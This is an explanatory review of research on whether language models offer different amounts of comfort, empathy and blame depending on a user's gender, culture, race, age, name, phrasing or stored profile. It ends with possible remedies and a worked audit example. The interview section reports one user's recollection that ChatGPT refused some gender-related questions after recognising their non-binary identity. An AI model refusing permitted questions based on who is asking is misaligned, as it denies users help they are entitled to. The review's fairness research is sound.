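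Judging by the scores, GPT-4o sided with the woman in roughly 60% of answers about a woman and a man, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) in 55%, and text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, in 82%. Because the models had to choose one spouse, the test can't separate leniency towards the woman from severity towards the man. It does show that first names can produce a gap even when nobody states their sex.

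Levy and colleagues also report that safety training reduces this bias. The seven models with safety training sided with the woman in an average of about 62% of answers, compared with 67% for the six without it. But two early OpenAI models account for the difference. Excluding them lowers the average for the group without safety training to about 61%, so the comparison is weak evidence that safety training reduces the bias.

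GenderBench's *relationship levy*, a later test based on this work, pairs a man's name with a woman's in each of 109 scenario templates. Bolzoni and Capraro report that GenderBench's wider set of tests showed a consistent tendency to favour women in 12 models.

*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a much smaller gap, from a paper in the November 2026 proceedings of GeBNLP, a workshop on gender bias in language processing. In controlled relationship scenarios, models rated men as more at fault than women by an average of 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The size of the gap varied with the model and the relationship norm involved. The average gap is only about 2% of the scale, but it could still change some verdicts if many cases are close calls.

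The differences were much larger when Bolzoni and Capraro asked models whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked every model each version of the question 50 times, with answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
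| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected abusing a woman but fully accepted torturing her. A general wish to protect women from suffering can't explain this difference. It looks more like a reaction to the phrase "abuse a woman", which people associate with real campaigns against violence. Across all ten models, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture. Mistral was an exception, with a significant gap only for torture.

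Microsoft Copilot gave the same answers as Llama 4 Scout. These two models and DeepSeek V4-Flash showed no gap, but each gave the lowest or highest possible answer every time. A question that leaves room for intermediate answers might reveal a difference. The 50 repetitions also show only that a model answers this one question consistently, and quarrels about housework may produce different results.

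The way a researcher asks the question can also hide a gap. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) asked six models directly which of two harassments was worse. Four mostly chose "equal" and two mostly chose harassing a woman. In an earlier study, GPT-4 also showed no gender difference when it ranked such acts openly, but Bolzoni and Capraro report that it accepted violence against a man more readily when it judged each case separately. When users describe a quarrel, the model is also judging a single case, because it receives only one version of their story.

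### Emotion, empathy and toughness

Stereotypes about feelings may link differences in how models judge men and women to differences in how they comfort them. In *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) gave models and people 12 one-sentence stories about a character who responds to someone else's feelings, and asked whether the character was more likely a man or a woman. The models chose a woman more often than people did, by roughly 20 to 50 percentage points depending on the language and the kind of empathy.

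Most of the stories are about giving empathy, but in two the character "also needs comfort" after noticing that somebody else is hurt or upset. A model that assumes those characters are women could also be quicker to assume that a female user wants reassurance. Dai and colleagues did not test replies to users in distress, but they found that the stereotype extended to advice. The models recommended subjects and careers that call for empathy, such as nursing, relatively more strongly to female students than to male ones.

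*Real Men are Tough* (2026) describes a counterpart for men, in which models attributed behaviour that fits traditional masculine norms to male characters even when the story gave ambiguous evidence or none. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed words marking the character's sex. Larger models endorsed such norms less when asked about them, but made stronger assumptions about men when the evidence was unclear. A model that assumes a man is tough may be less likely to comfort him.

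However, models do not seem to attribute more emotion to women in general. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the person's sex, and had six models choose from 26 emotions. Only 4 of 155 comparisons between men and women were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance, though the paper presents the results as evidence of bias. The statistical test did not account for the descriptions being paired, so it could have missed small differences.

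GPT-5 mini chose none of the 26 emotions significantly more often for one sex than the other. In the Reddit quarrels, however, it had the largest odds ratio for a female other party, and it rated women as more harmed and more deserving of sympathy. It therefore seems to treat men and women differently only when there is a conflict in which it can blame one person and protect another.

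## Does the tone change with race, culture, age or what the model infers about the user?

Models change their tone based on a user's stated or inferred identity, but not in the same way for every group studied. When users stated an identity, four models expressed less concern to people from Confucian cultures than to people from English-speaking ones, and slightly more to women than to men. The evidence on race is mixed and comes from a much older model. Studies of names, phrasing and stored profiles have mostly measured formality, stereotypes or accuracy, so they are weak evidence about comfort.

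### EPITOME, a scale for written empathy

Two of the studies score replies on a scale called EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed with clinical psychologists for online peer support (*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, 2020). A reply gets 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each of three parts. The example replies in the table are to someone about to have an anxiety attack.

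| Part | What the writer does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Shows an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks about feelings the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

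A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on all three. The scale overlaps with therapy-style language because a strong interpretation names the feeling and an exploration is often an open question. It has no separate score for emotional validation.

Eight trained crowdworkers scored about 10,000 replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network, and researchers used the scores to train a classifier that was right about 80% of the time. Such classifiers learned from messages that people wrote to each other, which are often much shorter than a chatbot's. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) also cites an earlier finding that models tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote. If so, a classifier may give a warm phrase a high score whether or not it suits the person, which makes it less useful for comparing cultures that show concern in different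 ways.

### When users state their culture

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of stated identity. It used 300 short accounts of emotional events that people had described in a survey, and gave each account a persona with a cultural region (eight options), a gender (four) and an age group (six). Any of the three could also be left blank, which gives 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 personas. The regions come from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which groups countries by shared values and labels one group of East Asian societies "Confucian".

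The simulated user first stated the persona and asked "Who am I?", then gave the account and asked for a response "based on my description and identity". The system prompt also told the model to consider the speaker. The results therefore show how models adapt their tone when asked to, and may not apply to a user who mentions a nationality in passing.

Malik and colleagues measured the effect of an attribute as the average EPITOME score with it minus the average score without it. They did this first with the attribute as the only information given to the model about the user, then with the other attributes included, averaging over their combinations.

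The table compares two regions with each other rather than with a no-persona baseline, because a model with no description of the user might ask more questions for that reason alone. Each figure is the score for Confucian personas minus the score for English-speaking ones.

| Model | Emotional reaction, culture alone | Emotional reaction, combined | Exploration, culture alone | Exploration, combined |
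|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.55 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.31 | −0.42 | −0.24 | −0.42 |

On a scale from 0 to 2, a difference of −0.50 could mean that half the replies dropped by one level. Personas from the Confucian region scored lowest of the eight regions on emotional reaction, in every model and both comparisons. Interpretation scores differed by less than 0.1. The models therefore showed about as much understanding of these users' feelings, but expressed less concern and asked fewer questions.

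Stating an African-Islamic culture also led to fewer questions, as stating a Confucian one did. It lowered exploration by more than 0.6 in three of the four models, compared with stating nothing.

One reason, judging by the wording of the replies, may be that discussing the values a user supposedly holds leaves less room to ask what happened. Llama's replies to Confucian personas used the words "filial" and "piety" unusually often, while "modesty" stood out for African-Islamic personas and "prayer" for Orthodox European ones.

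The models may also have inferred that these users felt less strongly. In a separate task, the models named the emotion in each account, and all four inferred less intense anger when the persona was Confucian. For the same account, one model answered "angry" for an English-speaking persona and "upset" for a Confucian one. Malik and colleagues found that this pattern did not match international survey data on emotions.

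A more reserved reply could still suit some East Asian users better than an effusive one. Malik and colleagues scored the replies automatically, so their results can't show whether people from these cultures would have felt less cared for.

### Gender and age in the same test

The gender differences were much smaller. The table shows how much each stated gender raised or lowered the emotional-reaction score. The first figure in each cell is for gender alone, and the second is for gender combined with culture and age.

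| Model | Men | Women | Non-binary | Gender-queer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | +0.01 / +0.04 | +0.11 / +0.15 | +0.06 / +0.10 | +0.02 / +0.10 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −0.01 / +0.01 | +0.03 / +0.04 | +0.04 / +0.02 | +0.05 / +0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 / +0.01 | +0.03 / +0.07 | +0.05 / +0.05 | +0.08 / +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.07 / −0.03 | +0.09 / +0.06 | +0.14 / −0.01 | +0.08 / −0.03 |

(These figures come from the paper's detailed results, because its summary appears to swap the rows for gender and culture.)

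Replies to women scored higher than replies to men in every model and in both comparisons. The gender gap is in the same direction as in replies about misconduct, even though most of the accounts here are not confessions. It ranges from about 0.02 to 0.11, which is equivalent to at most about one reply in nine moving up a level.

When users stated only their gender, non-binary users scored higher than women in three of the four models, but when the persona also included culture and age, women scored highest in all four.

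GPT-4o Mini's effect on questions also shrank when personas combined several attributes. When gender was the only attribute, its exploration score fell by 0.28 for non-binary users and 0.30 for gender-queer users, compared with 0.01 for men, so it expressed slightly more concern to these users but asked them much less. In combined personas, the falls were only 0.03 and 0.02. Perhaps an unusual attribute influences a reply more when it is the only one given. The difference between Confucian and English-speaking personas was more persistent, and in Gemini it grew.

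When the persona combined several attributes, all four models showed the most emotional reaction to users under 18. Scores for these users rose by 0.05 in GPT-4o Mini and by 0.16 to 0.20 in the others. Most people would want an assistant to be gentler with a child, so this difference is easier to defend than one based on culture. For people aged 55 and over, Llama's score rose by 0.12 and DeepSeek's hardly changed, so the models did not simply become cooler as users got older.

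### When the model infers race from a post

People who write about a bad week seldom mention their race, but their messages may contain hints of it. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-4 responded to such hints in Reddit posts from people seeking mental-health support. The study used a June 2023 version of the model, so its figures are not a guide to current assistants.

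GPT-4 first inferred each poster's ethnicity, age and gender, sometimes from indirect signs such as a mention of "knotless braids", which it associated with Black culture. In a check of 100 posts, its labels for race matched a researcher's 94% of the time. The main comparison covered 253 posters GPT-4 classified as Black, 58 as Asian, 47 as white and 520 as of unknown race.

The researchers then had GPT-4 answer the posts under several instructions, such as writing like a clinician or like a member of a mental-health forum, and used EPITOME classifiers to score the replies for empathy. Replies to apparently Black posters showed 2% to 15% less empathy than replies to white posters or posters of unknown race, and replies to apparently Asian posters showed 5% to 17% less. Gabriel and colleagues found no such differences by gender or age.

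Other Reddit users had also treated these posters unequally. Their replies to apparently Black posters scored 0.447 on average, about 11% lower than the 0.503 average for replies to white posters. A model trained on similar conversations could have learned the difference from people.

These were different posts, however, and may have been about different problems. Gabriel and colleagues therefore made matched versions of 11 posts that gave no clues, adding either a statement such as "I am a 32yo Black woman" or an indirect hint. The race gap was no longer consistent:

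| Person described | Stated outright | Hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Black man | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| White woman | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| White man | 0.49 | 0.49 |

GPT-4 scored 0.53 on the original posts. A Black woman who stated her race and sex received the least empathy and a white woman the most, but Black men received more empathy than white men. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a modest gap. Still, this is the only matched comparison in the study, and it suggests that much of the gap in the real posts came from what people wrote about rather than from race alone. Black users would still be worse off if people describing racism received less sympathy than people describing exam stress.

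The gap also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4 to take the poster's race, gender and age into account, they found no significant differences between groups, although the small number of white posters made differences hard to detect.

Tonneau and colleagues found similar shifts for Black and white users in newer models when the type of cue stayed the same, but they did not measure warmth.

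### Names

An assistant can have access to a user's name even if the user doesn't mention it in the current conversation. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats, mostly because its memory feature had stored one. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether those names affected the answers in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI. They had six models answer the first messages of real conversations with different names on file.

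An AI judge rated the replies on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity, and tone and politeness. The researchers found no significant differences in quality by gender or race. This is evidence against a large difference in courtesy, but equally polite replies can still differ in how much comfort they offer. Many of the messages also asked for help with tasks such as writing a résumé, where comfort would be out of place.

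The study also measured harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. To allow for chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes (nursing for John) from the rate of ordinary ones. The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across random English messages. It was highest for story requests, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models.

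Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred replies, made these biases 3 to 12 times smaller. Before it, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with something about infants for a user named Melissa and something about chromosomes for one named Anthony. Afterwards, it answered 11 for both. Post-training doesn't always make tone more equal, though. In the small Qwen models, it widened the gap in how gently they treated men and women who had wronged a partner.

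When Eloundou and colleagues told their judge which reply had gone to which group, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups from the judge. The same problem may affect GAMA-Bench, whose judge could see the user's sex.

### Phrasing more common among women

A user's writing style can affect a reply even when the model isn't given the user's name. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), Van Koevering and Field of Johns Hopkins University tested four habits that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once with these features and once without.

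One version reads "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and its counterpart reads "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". Four models (GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral and a small Llama) then wrote the documents.

The phrasing associated with women tended to produce plainer, less formal writing. The effect was clearest in emails and job applications, and its strength varied between models. The difference in word count was significant only for GPT-4's emails, although the paper describes the replies as shorter. The models' copying of the user's style explained at most about a third of the variation in complexity.

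Adding an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name did not significantly change any of the measures of complexity. However, a sign-off is a weak cue to the user's sex, because the user may be drafting a letter for someone else.

None of this measured warmth. The closest measure was politeness, which did not differ significantly between the two sets of replies, even though the requests phrased in the way associated with women were 7 to 60 times as polite. The politeness of the replies seems to have depended on the kind of document requested, not on the person asking. In a personal conversation, hedges and tag questions might have a stronger effect on how comforting the replies are, because "Maybe I overreacted, don't you think?" can sound more like a request for reassurance than "Did I overreact?" Van Koevering and Field tested only workplace writing, so this is speculation.

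The effect on a typical woman is also likely to be smaller than in the experiment. Only about 5% of the real requests in the collection contained a hedge and fewer than 1% a tag question, while the rewritten requests combined several such features. Men who write this way would get the same plainer documents. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that Van Koevering thinks slang or British spelling could change replies too, though the study didn't cover them.

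### Stored profiles

A profile can give an assistant far more information about a user than a name can. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) placed invented user profiles in the instructions of 15 models to test whether they affected the models' understanding of emotions. Thirty profiles came in an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. In the advantaged version of one profile, a historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and owns a Georgian townhouse. In the disadvantaged version, the historian teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay for research materials.

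The models then answered multiple-choice questions about other people's feelings. In one question, Kevin receives an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. The user's background doesn't affect how Kevin feels, but a model given the user's profile might answer "pride" or "relief". Human reviewers had helped remove nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on who was answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

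| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six models, including the first three in the table, were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Qwen2.5 was almost 7 points more accurate for disadvantaged users. The other eight showed no significant difference. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including any user profile lowered accuracy by at least 10 points, much more than the difference between the two kinds of user. Irrelevant personal information seems to have interfered with its answers regardless of who the user was.

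Fang and colleagues then used 81 simpler profiles that combined age, gender, religion and race. They repeated the test of understanding and added a second test, in which models chose the best advice for someone in a difficult situation. The table lists the differences in the detailed results that were significant at the 5% level.

| Profile | Understanding: better | Understanding: worse | Advice: better | Advice: worse |
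|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | None | Qwen3 4B | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Non-binary, compared with men | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1-Distill-Llama | Qwen3 4B | Mistral Large, Qwen3 4B, DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Muslim, compared with Christian | None | Mistral Large, Qwen3 4B | None | None |
| 65 and over, compared with 35–64 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large | R1-Distill-Llama | None | None |
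| Black, compared with white | None | None | R1-Distill-Llama | None |
| Asian, compared with white | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | None | None |

Some models did better for a given group and others did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 4B did better for non-binary users on one test and worse on the other. The largest difference in understanding was in Mistral Large, which scored 6.1 percentage points lower for Muslim users, and most of the other differences were between 1 and 5 points. With so many comparisons, some of these results are probably due to chance. The paper's main text also describes Qwen3 4B as more accurate for Muslim and non-binary users, but the detailed results show the opposite.

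The tests scored only whether answers were right, so a model could have become less accurate about feelings while sounding just as warm. That might be worse than sounding cold, because a user would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Profiles also make models more likely to agree with users who are wrong, and a warm tone wouldn't reveal that either.

### What users report

Interviews can pick up things these scales miss. In 2024, Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025). Nine were non-binary or transgender people, eight were women and eight were men. Participants read short stories that the free version, based on GPT-3.5, had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" doing something ordinary, such as buying a car.

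Several non-binary and transgender participants found the stories about non-binary people condescending or stereotyped. One thought the message was that a non-binary person is "as good as a man or a woman", as if that had been in doubt. Another objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". The stories made even buying a car a statement about identity. Some women disliked how emotional and hesitant the female characters were, while men had fewer complaints.

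These reactions were to fiction about a group, so they are not evidence that ChatGPT comforted non-binary users in a condescending way. Only one participant described a change in how ChatGPT spoke to them, saying that after it recognised their non-binary identity, it "started giving us different answers and got a tone", and refused to answer some questions about gender. One recollection is not enough to establish how common this was, or whether the questions themselves caused the change.

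The stories do resemble some of the replies that Malik and colleagues collected. In DeepSeek's replies to gender-queer users, the user's stated identity accounted for slightly more of the variation than the event they described. Someone who mentions being gender-queer while writing about a pet's death could therefore get a sympathetic reply about being gender-queer. EPITOME might give that reply a high score, but the user could reasonably feel unheard.

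### Competing explanations

Models might treat people better when they belong to groups that society treats better. The six models that understood emotions better with privileged profiles fit this explanation. But we would then also expect more warmth for men than for women, and Malik and colleagues found more warmth for women in all four of their models.

Stereotypes about emotion explain more of the differences in warmth. People often stereotype women and children as emotional and East Asians as reserved, and the models expressed more concern to women and children and less to East Asians. This explanation would also fit the evidence that models offer more comfort when they assume a user wants emotional support. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o Mini expressed more concern to non-binary users but asked them fewer questions.

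Neither explanation can account for the results with stored profiles, where the same group did better in one model and worse in another. The results depend on the model and the type of cue as well as the group, so a developer can't test one kind of identity and assume that the results will hold for others. GPT-4o Mini, for example, had one of the smaller gaps in emotional reaction between men and women, but when users stated only their culture, it had the largest gap in questions between Confucian and English-speaking users.

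## When is a difference in tone unfair, and what reduces it?

A difference in tone is easier to defend when it responds to something the user has said than when it depends only on the user's sex. Concern about physical danger justifies treating men and women differently in some cases, but far too few to justify the measured gaps. Several remedies look plausible, but no experiment seems to have measured the gap in how much comfort or blame men and women receive before and after applying one. The closest tests concern race, stored profiles and film recommendations.

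### A user who read a partner's messages

GAMA-Bench has a category for invasions of privacy, such as a user reading a partner's private messages out of suspicion. Across the ten models that Si and colleagues tested, replies to women in this category gave 11 percentage points more space to empathy and 16 points less to correction. They were also 26 points less likely to hold the user fully responsible.

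One view is that the same conduct deserves the same reply. The best argument for it is that a man's privacy is worth as much as a woman's, so an assistant that excuses a woman for reading her boyfriend's messages is unfair to him, and hasn't heard his side. The user's sex is also very weak evidence of why this particular person looked. Harshness towards men may also do harm, because a man who confesses something shameful and gets a lecture may not ask for help again, though nobody has measured this. *Will AI chatbots help more men seek mental healthcare?* (WFSU News, 2026) reports that men account for nearly 80% of suicides but are half as likely as women to seek mental health treatment.

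Equal treatment in this sense allows different wording. An assistant can reasonably answer a user who sounds frightened differently from one who sounds pleased with themselves, because the two have given it different information.

Others argue that identity is useful information. Malik and colleagues start from the idea that culture, age and gender shape emotional experience, so a reply that ignores them may be too generic to help. In their opening example, a woman from a Confucian culture gets a reply that draws on her culture, while a man from an English-speaking culture gets help solving the problem. If the user who read the messages confesses, a family's expectations about marriage could affect what happens next, and good advice would take that into account.

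This argument works better for advice than for warmth. A group's average preference is a poor guide to how much comfort one member wants, and a model may have the average wrong. Models also don't seem to adjust their double standard to local customs. Sharma and colleagues repeated part of their Reddit-quarrel experiment with models playing people from 19 countries, including Norway and Pakistan. In the three models with enough changed verdicts to compare, blame increased for every country when the other party was female. The size of the increase had no clear link to how equal men and women are in each country.

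A woman who receives the gentler reply could also object to it. If an assistant attributes her snooping to insecurity but a man's to his choices, it excuses her for something it holds him responsible for, which resembles benevolent sexism. This objection applies more to the gap in blame than to the gap in empathy. A friend can say "you must feel awful" and also "you shouldn't have looked", and the slight comes from leaving out the second remark.

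### Does physical risk justify the difference?

The most serious defence of unequal replies is that men are, on average, more dangerous to their partners than women are. Reading a partner's messages can be part of a pattern of control, so an assistant might reasonably be warier of a man who does it. A woman might also have read them because she was afraid.

In GAMA-Bench, the gaps shrink but persist in disputes with strangers and colleagues whose sex the user doesn't mention. If risk explained the gaps, they should largely disappear in these disputes. The remaining gaps could reflect men being more dangerous to strangers as well, but the models blamed men more even though they rated these public disputes as almost equally severe for men and women.

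The gaps are also largest for mild misconduct, where physical danger is lowest. This could partly be a ceiling effect, because a model that already blames nearly everyone for extreme coercion can't blame men much more. But the number of punitive words has no such ceiling, and Si and colleagues found that the gap in that number also tended to shrink as the misconduct got worse.

The risk argument holds in part. In conflicts between couples, models rated men's behaviour 0.40 points more severe than women's on the five-point scale. Of the five kinds of conflict, the gap was widest for mild violence (0.49) and narrowest for emotional blackmail (0.34). A concern for safety would produce that order, though the differences are small. An assistant may have good reason to add a warning when a man describes using force against a woman, but it has no comparable reason to blame a man more than a woman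 for reading a partner's messages.

It is better for an assistant to ask about danger than to guess it from the user's sex. It could say to both users: "Reading their messages was a breach of trust, even if you were worried. Is either of you ever afraid of how the other will react?" The answer would be much more informative than the user's sex, and the question adds only one sentence. Asking would also help a man whose girlfriend is abusing him, since models detect that kind of abuse somewhat less often.

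### Changing the tone, or asking what the user wants

The simplest remedy, a setting that makes the assistant less warm, can reduce comfort for everyone without making it equal. In a hypothetical example, a model comforts 60% of women and 40% of men who describe the same conduct. A setting that halves both rates would cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 10, but the model would still comfort women 1.5 times as often as men.

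Giving the model a different persona may not help either. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tested models with questions about ambiguous stories, such as one in which a man and a woman are both late for a board meeting, and concluded that steering a model towards a persona redistributes bias instead of reducing it. The instruction to answer as a licensed therapist is more promising because it reduced endorsement, where the clearest harm lies, while increasing comfort. But the study that tested this instruction did not vary the user's sex.

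Another approach is to have the model check its own draft. In *MATE* (2025), GPT-4o criticised and rewrote each reply before the user saw it, with instructions to avoid stock phrases and indiscriminate agreement. This targets comfort that doesn't fit the conversation. It might not reduce a gender gap, because the model checks each reply without comparing it to what it would have written to someone of the other sex.

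An assistant could also ask, "Do you want support, advice, or my honest opinion?" instead of guessing, sometimes wrongly, that the user wants reassurance. Men would still get less comfort if they asked for support less often, just as they seek treatment less often, but that gap would come from users' own choices. The user's answer should affect only the amount of comfort. Someone who chooses support still needs to know that reading the messages was wrong.

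### Removing identity details

Deleting every mention of sex from a matched pair of prompts makes them identical, so any remaining difference between the replies is due to chance. This remedy works by definition for users who state their sex outright, but real messages contain many other clues to a user's sex.

Deleting "I am a man" leaves "my girlfriend" in place, and in the Reddit quarrels the other party's sex mattered more than the user's. A filter would have to change both people's details, for example by writing "partner" and "they" throughout. Some stories stop making sense after such changes. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o swap the sexes in the posts, it had to move pregnancies from one character to another, and they told it to reject any story whose conflict made sense for only one sex.

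Subtler clues are harder to remove. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations that hinted at the user's race, sex or age through food, hobbies and slang without ever stating it, then asked for five film recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models.

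A filter could rewrite the user's style as well, but Van Koevering and Field point out that this uses extra tokens, which would in effect charge people for writing in a way more common among women. The filter might also override a style the user prefers. Van Koevering and Field would rather train models to write for a document's intended reader than to match the style of the request.

Telling a model to ignore identity is easier than deleting the details, but unreliable. When Gabriel and colleagues gave GPT-4 this instruction in their study of Reddit posts about mental health, it still expressed less warmth to posters it had classified as Black than to those it had classified as white. Telling GPT-4 to take identity into account worked better, but neither instruction removed the differences in GPT-3.5. This is the closest published test of a remedy for unequal empathy, but it concerned race,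 used old models and compared different people's posts instead of matched pairs.

Stored profiles are easier to deal with because a developer can leave them out. Many models did better on Fang and colleagues' tests of understanding other people's emotions when they had no profile. It therefore seems sensible to leave the profile out of conversations where it isn't relevant, although nobody has checked how this affects tone.

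### New rubrics and preference data

Developers could also use training to remove the difference. They could start with the scoring rubric, since its wording can slightly change how often a model agrees with users when it shouldn't. A better rubric might score comfort and blame separately, and the developer could hide the user's sex from the AI judge. No published experiment has tested whether these changes narrow the gender gap.

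Some evidence supports changing the preference data. Fang and colleagues attached random user profiles to general questions and generated five answers to each. The preferred answers were correct, were not influenced by the profile and stated that the profile was irrelevant. The rejected answers were wrong. The researchers then trained two small models on 500 examples and measured how much better each model understood emotions when the user's profile was advantaged.

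| Measure | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), before and after | Qwen3 (1.7 billion), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for advantaged users (points) | 5.5 → −2.3 | 1.7 → 0.4 |
| Understanding of emotions | 53.3% → 63.7% | 59.1% → 60.3% |
| General knowledge | 55.7% → 62.4% | 59.6% → 66.4% |
| Following instructions | 59.5% → 55.4% | 60.9% → 58.8% |

The gap shrank in both models, but in Gemma it also reversed, so disadvantaged users got the more accurate answers. Fernandes and colleagues warn about this over-correction and recommend checking any remedy on several measures. Both models also got worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had learned to disregard part of their input.

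The experiment can't show that learning to ignore profiles caused the improvement. Every rejected answer was wrong, so the training also rewarded accuracy in general. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same questions without profiles. They measured the accuracy of the answers, not their warmth. A developer could apply the method to tone by building examples from matched pairs and preferring replies that assign the same blame to both users.

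Having a model reason for longer is not a dependable substitute for retraining. Longer reasoning did not reliably narrow the gaps in GAMA-Bench, although Fang and colleagues found that user profiles affected reasoning versions of models less than standard versions.

### Steering the model's internal numbers

Researchers have changed how much a model comforts people by steering its assumptions about what the user wants. This would change comfort for everyone, so to reduce a gap between groups, a developer would instead remove the model's internal signal of the user's identity.

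Yan and colleagues did this for film recommendations. They compared a model's internal numbers in conversations with and without hints of identity, and averaged the differences to find a direction, v, scaled to length 1. While the model wrote its answer, they subtracted the part of its numbers that lay along v:

> new numbers = old numbers − α × (v · old numbers) × v

Setting α to 1 removes the signal exactly. The researchers raised α as high as 5, which reverses the signal and makes it four times its original strength.

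At that setting, steering changed Qwen3-8B's recommendations more than an instruction to ignore the user's demographics did. The change was up to 9.2 times as large for hints of age, but only 2.5 to 2.8 times as large for hints of gender. In Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes made recommendations more stereotypical. Steering reduced the share of films associated with the user's gender by up to 17 percentage points, but left the share associated with the user's race almost unchanged. The side effects were small, with scores on a general knowledge test falling by no more than 2.8 points.

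But removing the signal for one kind of identity often affected another. In Qwen3-8B, removing the signal for race also reduced films associated with age. That could be harmful, because an assistant has to recognize that it is talking to a child in order to adapt. Yan and colleagues consider their method a diagnostic tool that isn't ready for use in products. It also requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

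*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also looks for bias by raising and lowering a model's internal signal for gender or race in small steps and checking whether the model's decisions change. This avoids rewriting the user's story, which can introduce accidental differences.

For now, leaving out profiles and replacing needless mentions of sex are the easiest remedies to justify, because a model can't react to information it doesn't have. For subtler clues, steering has the clearest measured effect, but that effect was measured only in small models recommending films.

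### A small audit

Anyone with access to an assistant can measure a gap and check whether a remedy narrows it. Suppose an auditor writes 200 matched pairs of prompts about misconduct, gets one reply to each prompt, and labels a reply "lenient" if it doesn't hold the user fully responsible. The two labels match in 170 pairs. Only the reply to the woman is lenient in 21 pairs, and only the reply to the man in 9.

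> gap = (21 − 9) / 200 = 6 percentage points

If the user's sex made no difference, each of the 30 pairs with different labels would be equally likely to favour the woman or the man, like a coin toss. Thirty fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 about 4% of the time, so the two-sided p-value from the exact form of McNemar's test is 0.04.

This is barely significant at the usual 5% level. If a single pair had gone the other way, the split would have been 20 to 10 and the p-value 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the difference could be trivial or serious. An auditor who tests ten independent measures has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when none exists, and should correct for this or choose the main measure in advance.

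Some of the 30 differences will be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues got five verdicts from each model on the same texts, and GPT-5 mini's individual verdicts matched its majority verdict 90% to 93% of the time. At that rate, two runs on identical prompts would disagree in at least 20 of 200 cases. These disagreements don't create a gap on average, but they can hide or exaggerate a real one.

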